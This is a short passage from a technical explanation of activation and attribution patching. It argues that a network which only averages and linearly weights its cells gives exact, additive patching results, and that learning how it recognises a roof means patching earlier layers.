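The result would be unusually easy to interpret because, after the cells, the network only averages and applies linear weights. Each swap therefore changes the logit difference by a fixed amount, whatever the other cells contain, and attribution patching would be exact. The recovery scores of all the cells add up to exactly 1, and restoring a cell changes the logit difference by as much as corrupting it does. To learn how the network recognises a roof, the experimenter would have to patch earlier layers, where the ellipsoids again have no shared order.
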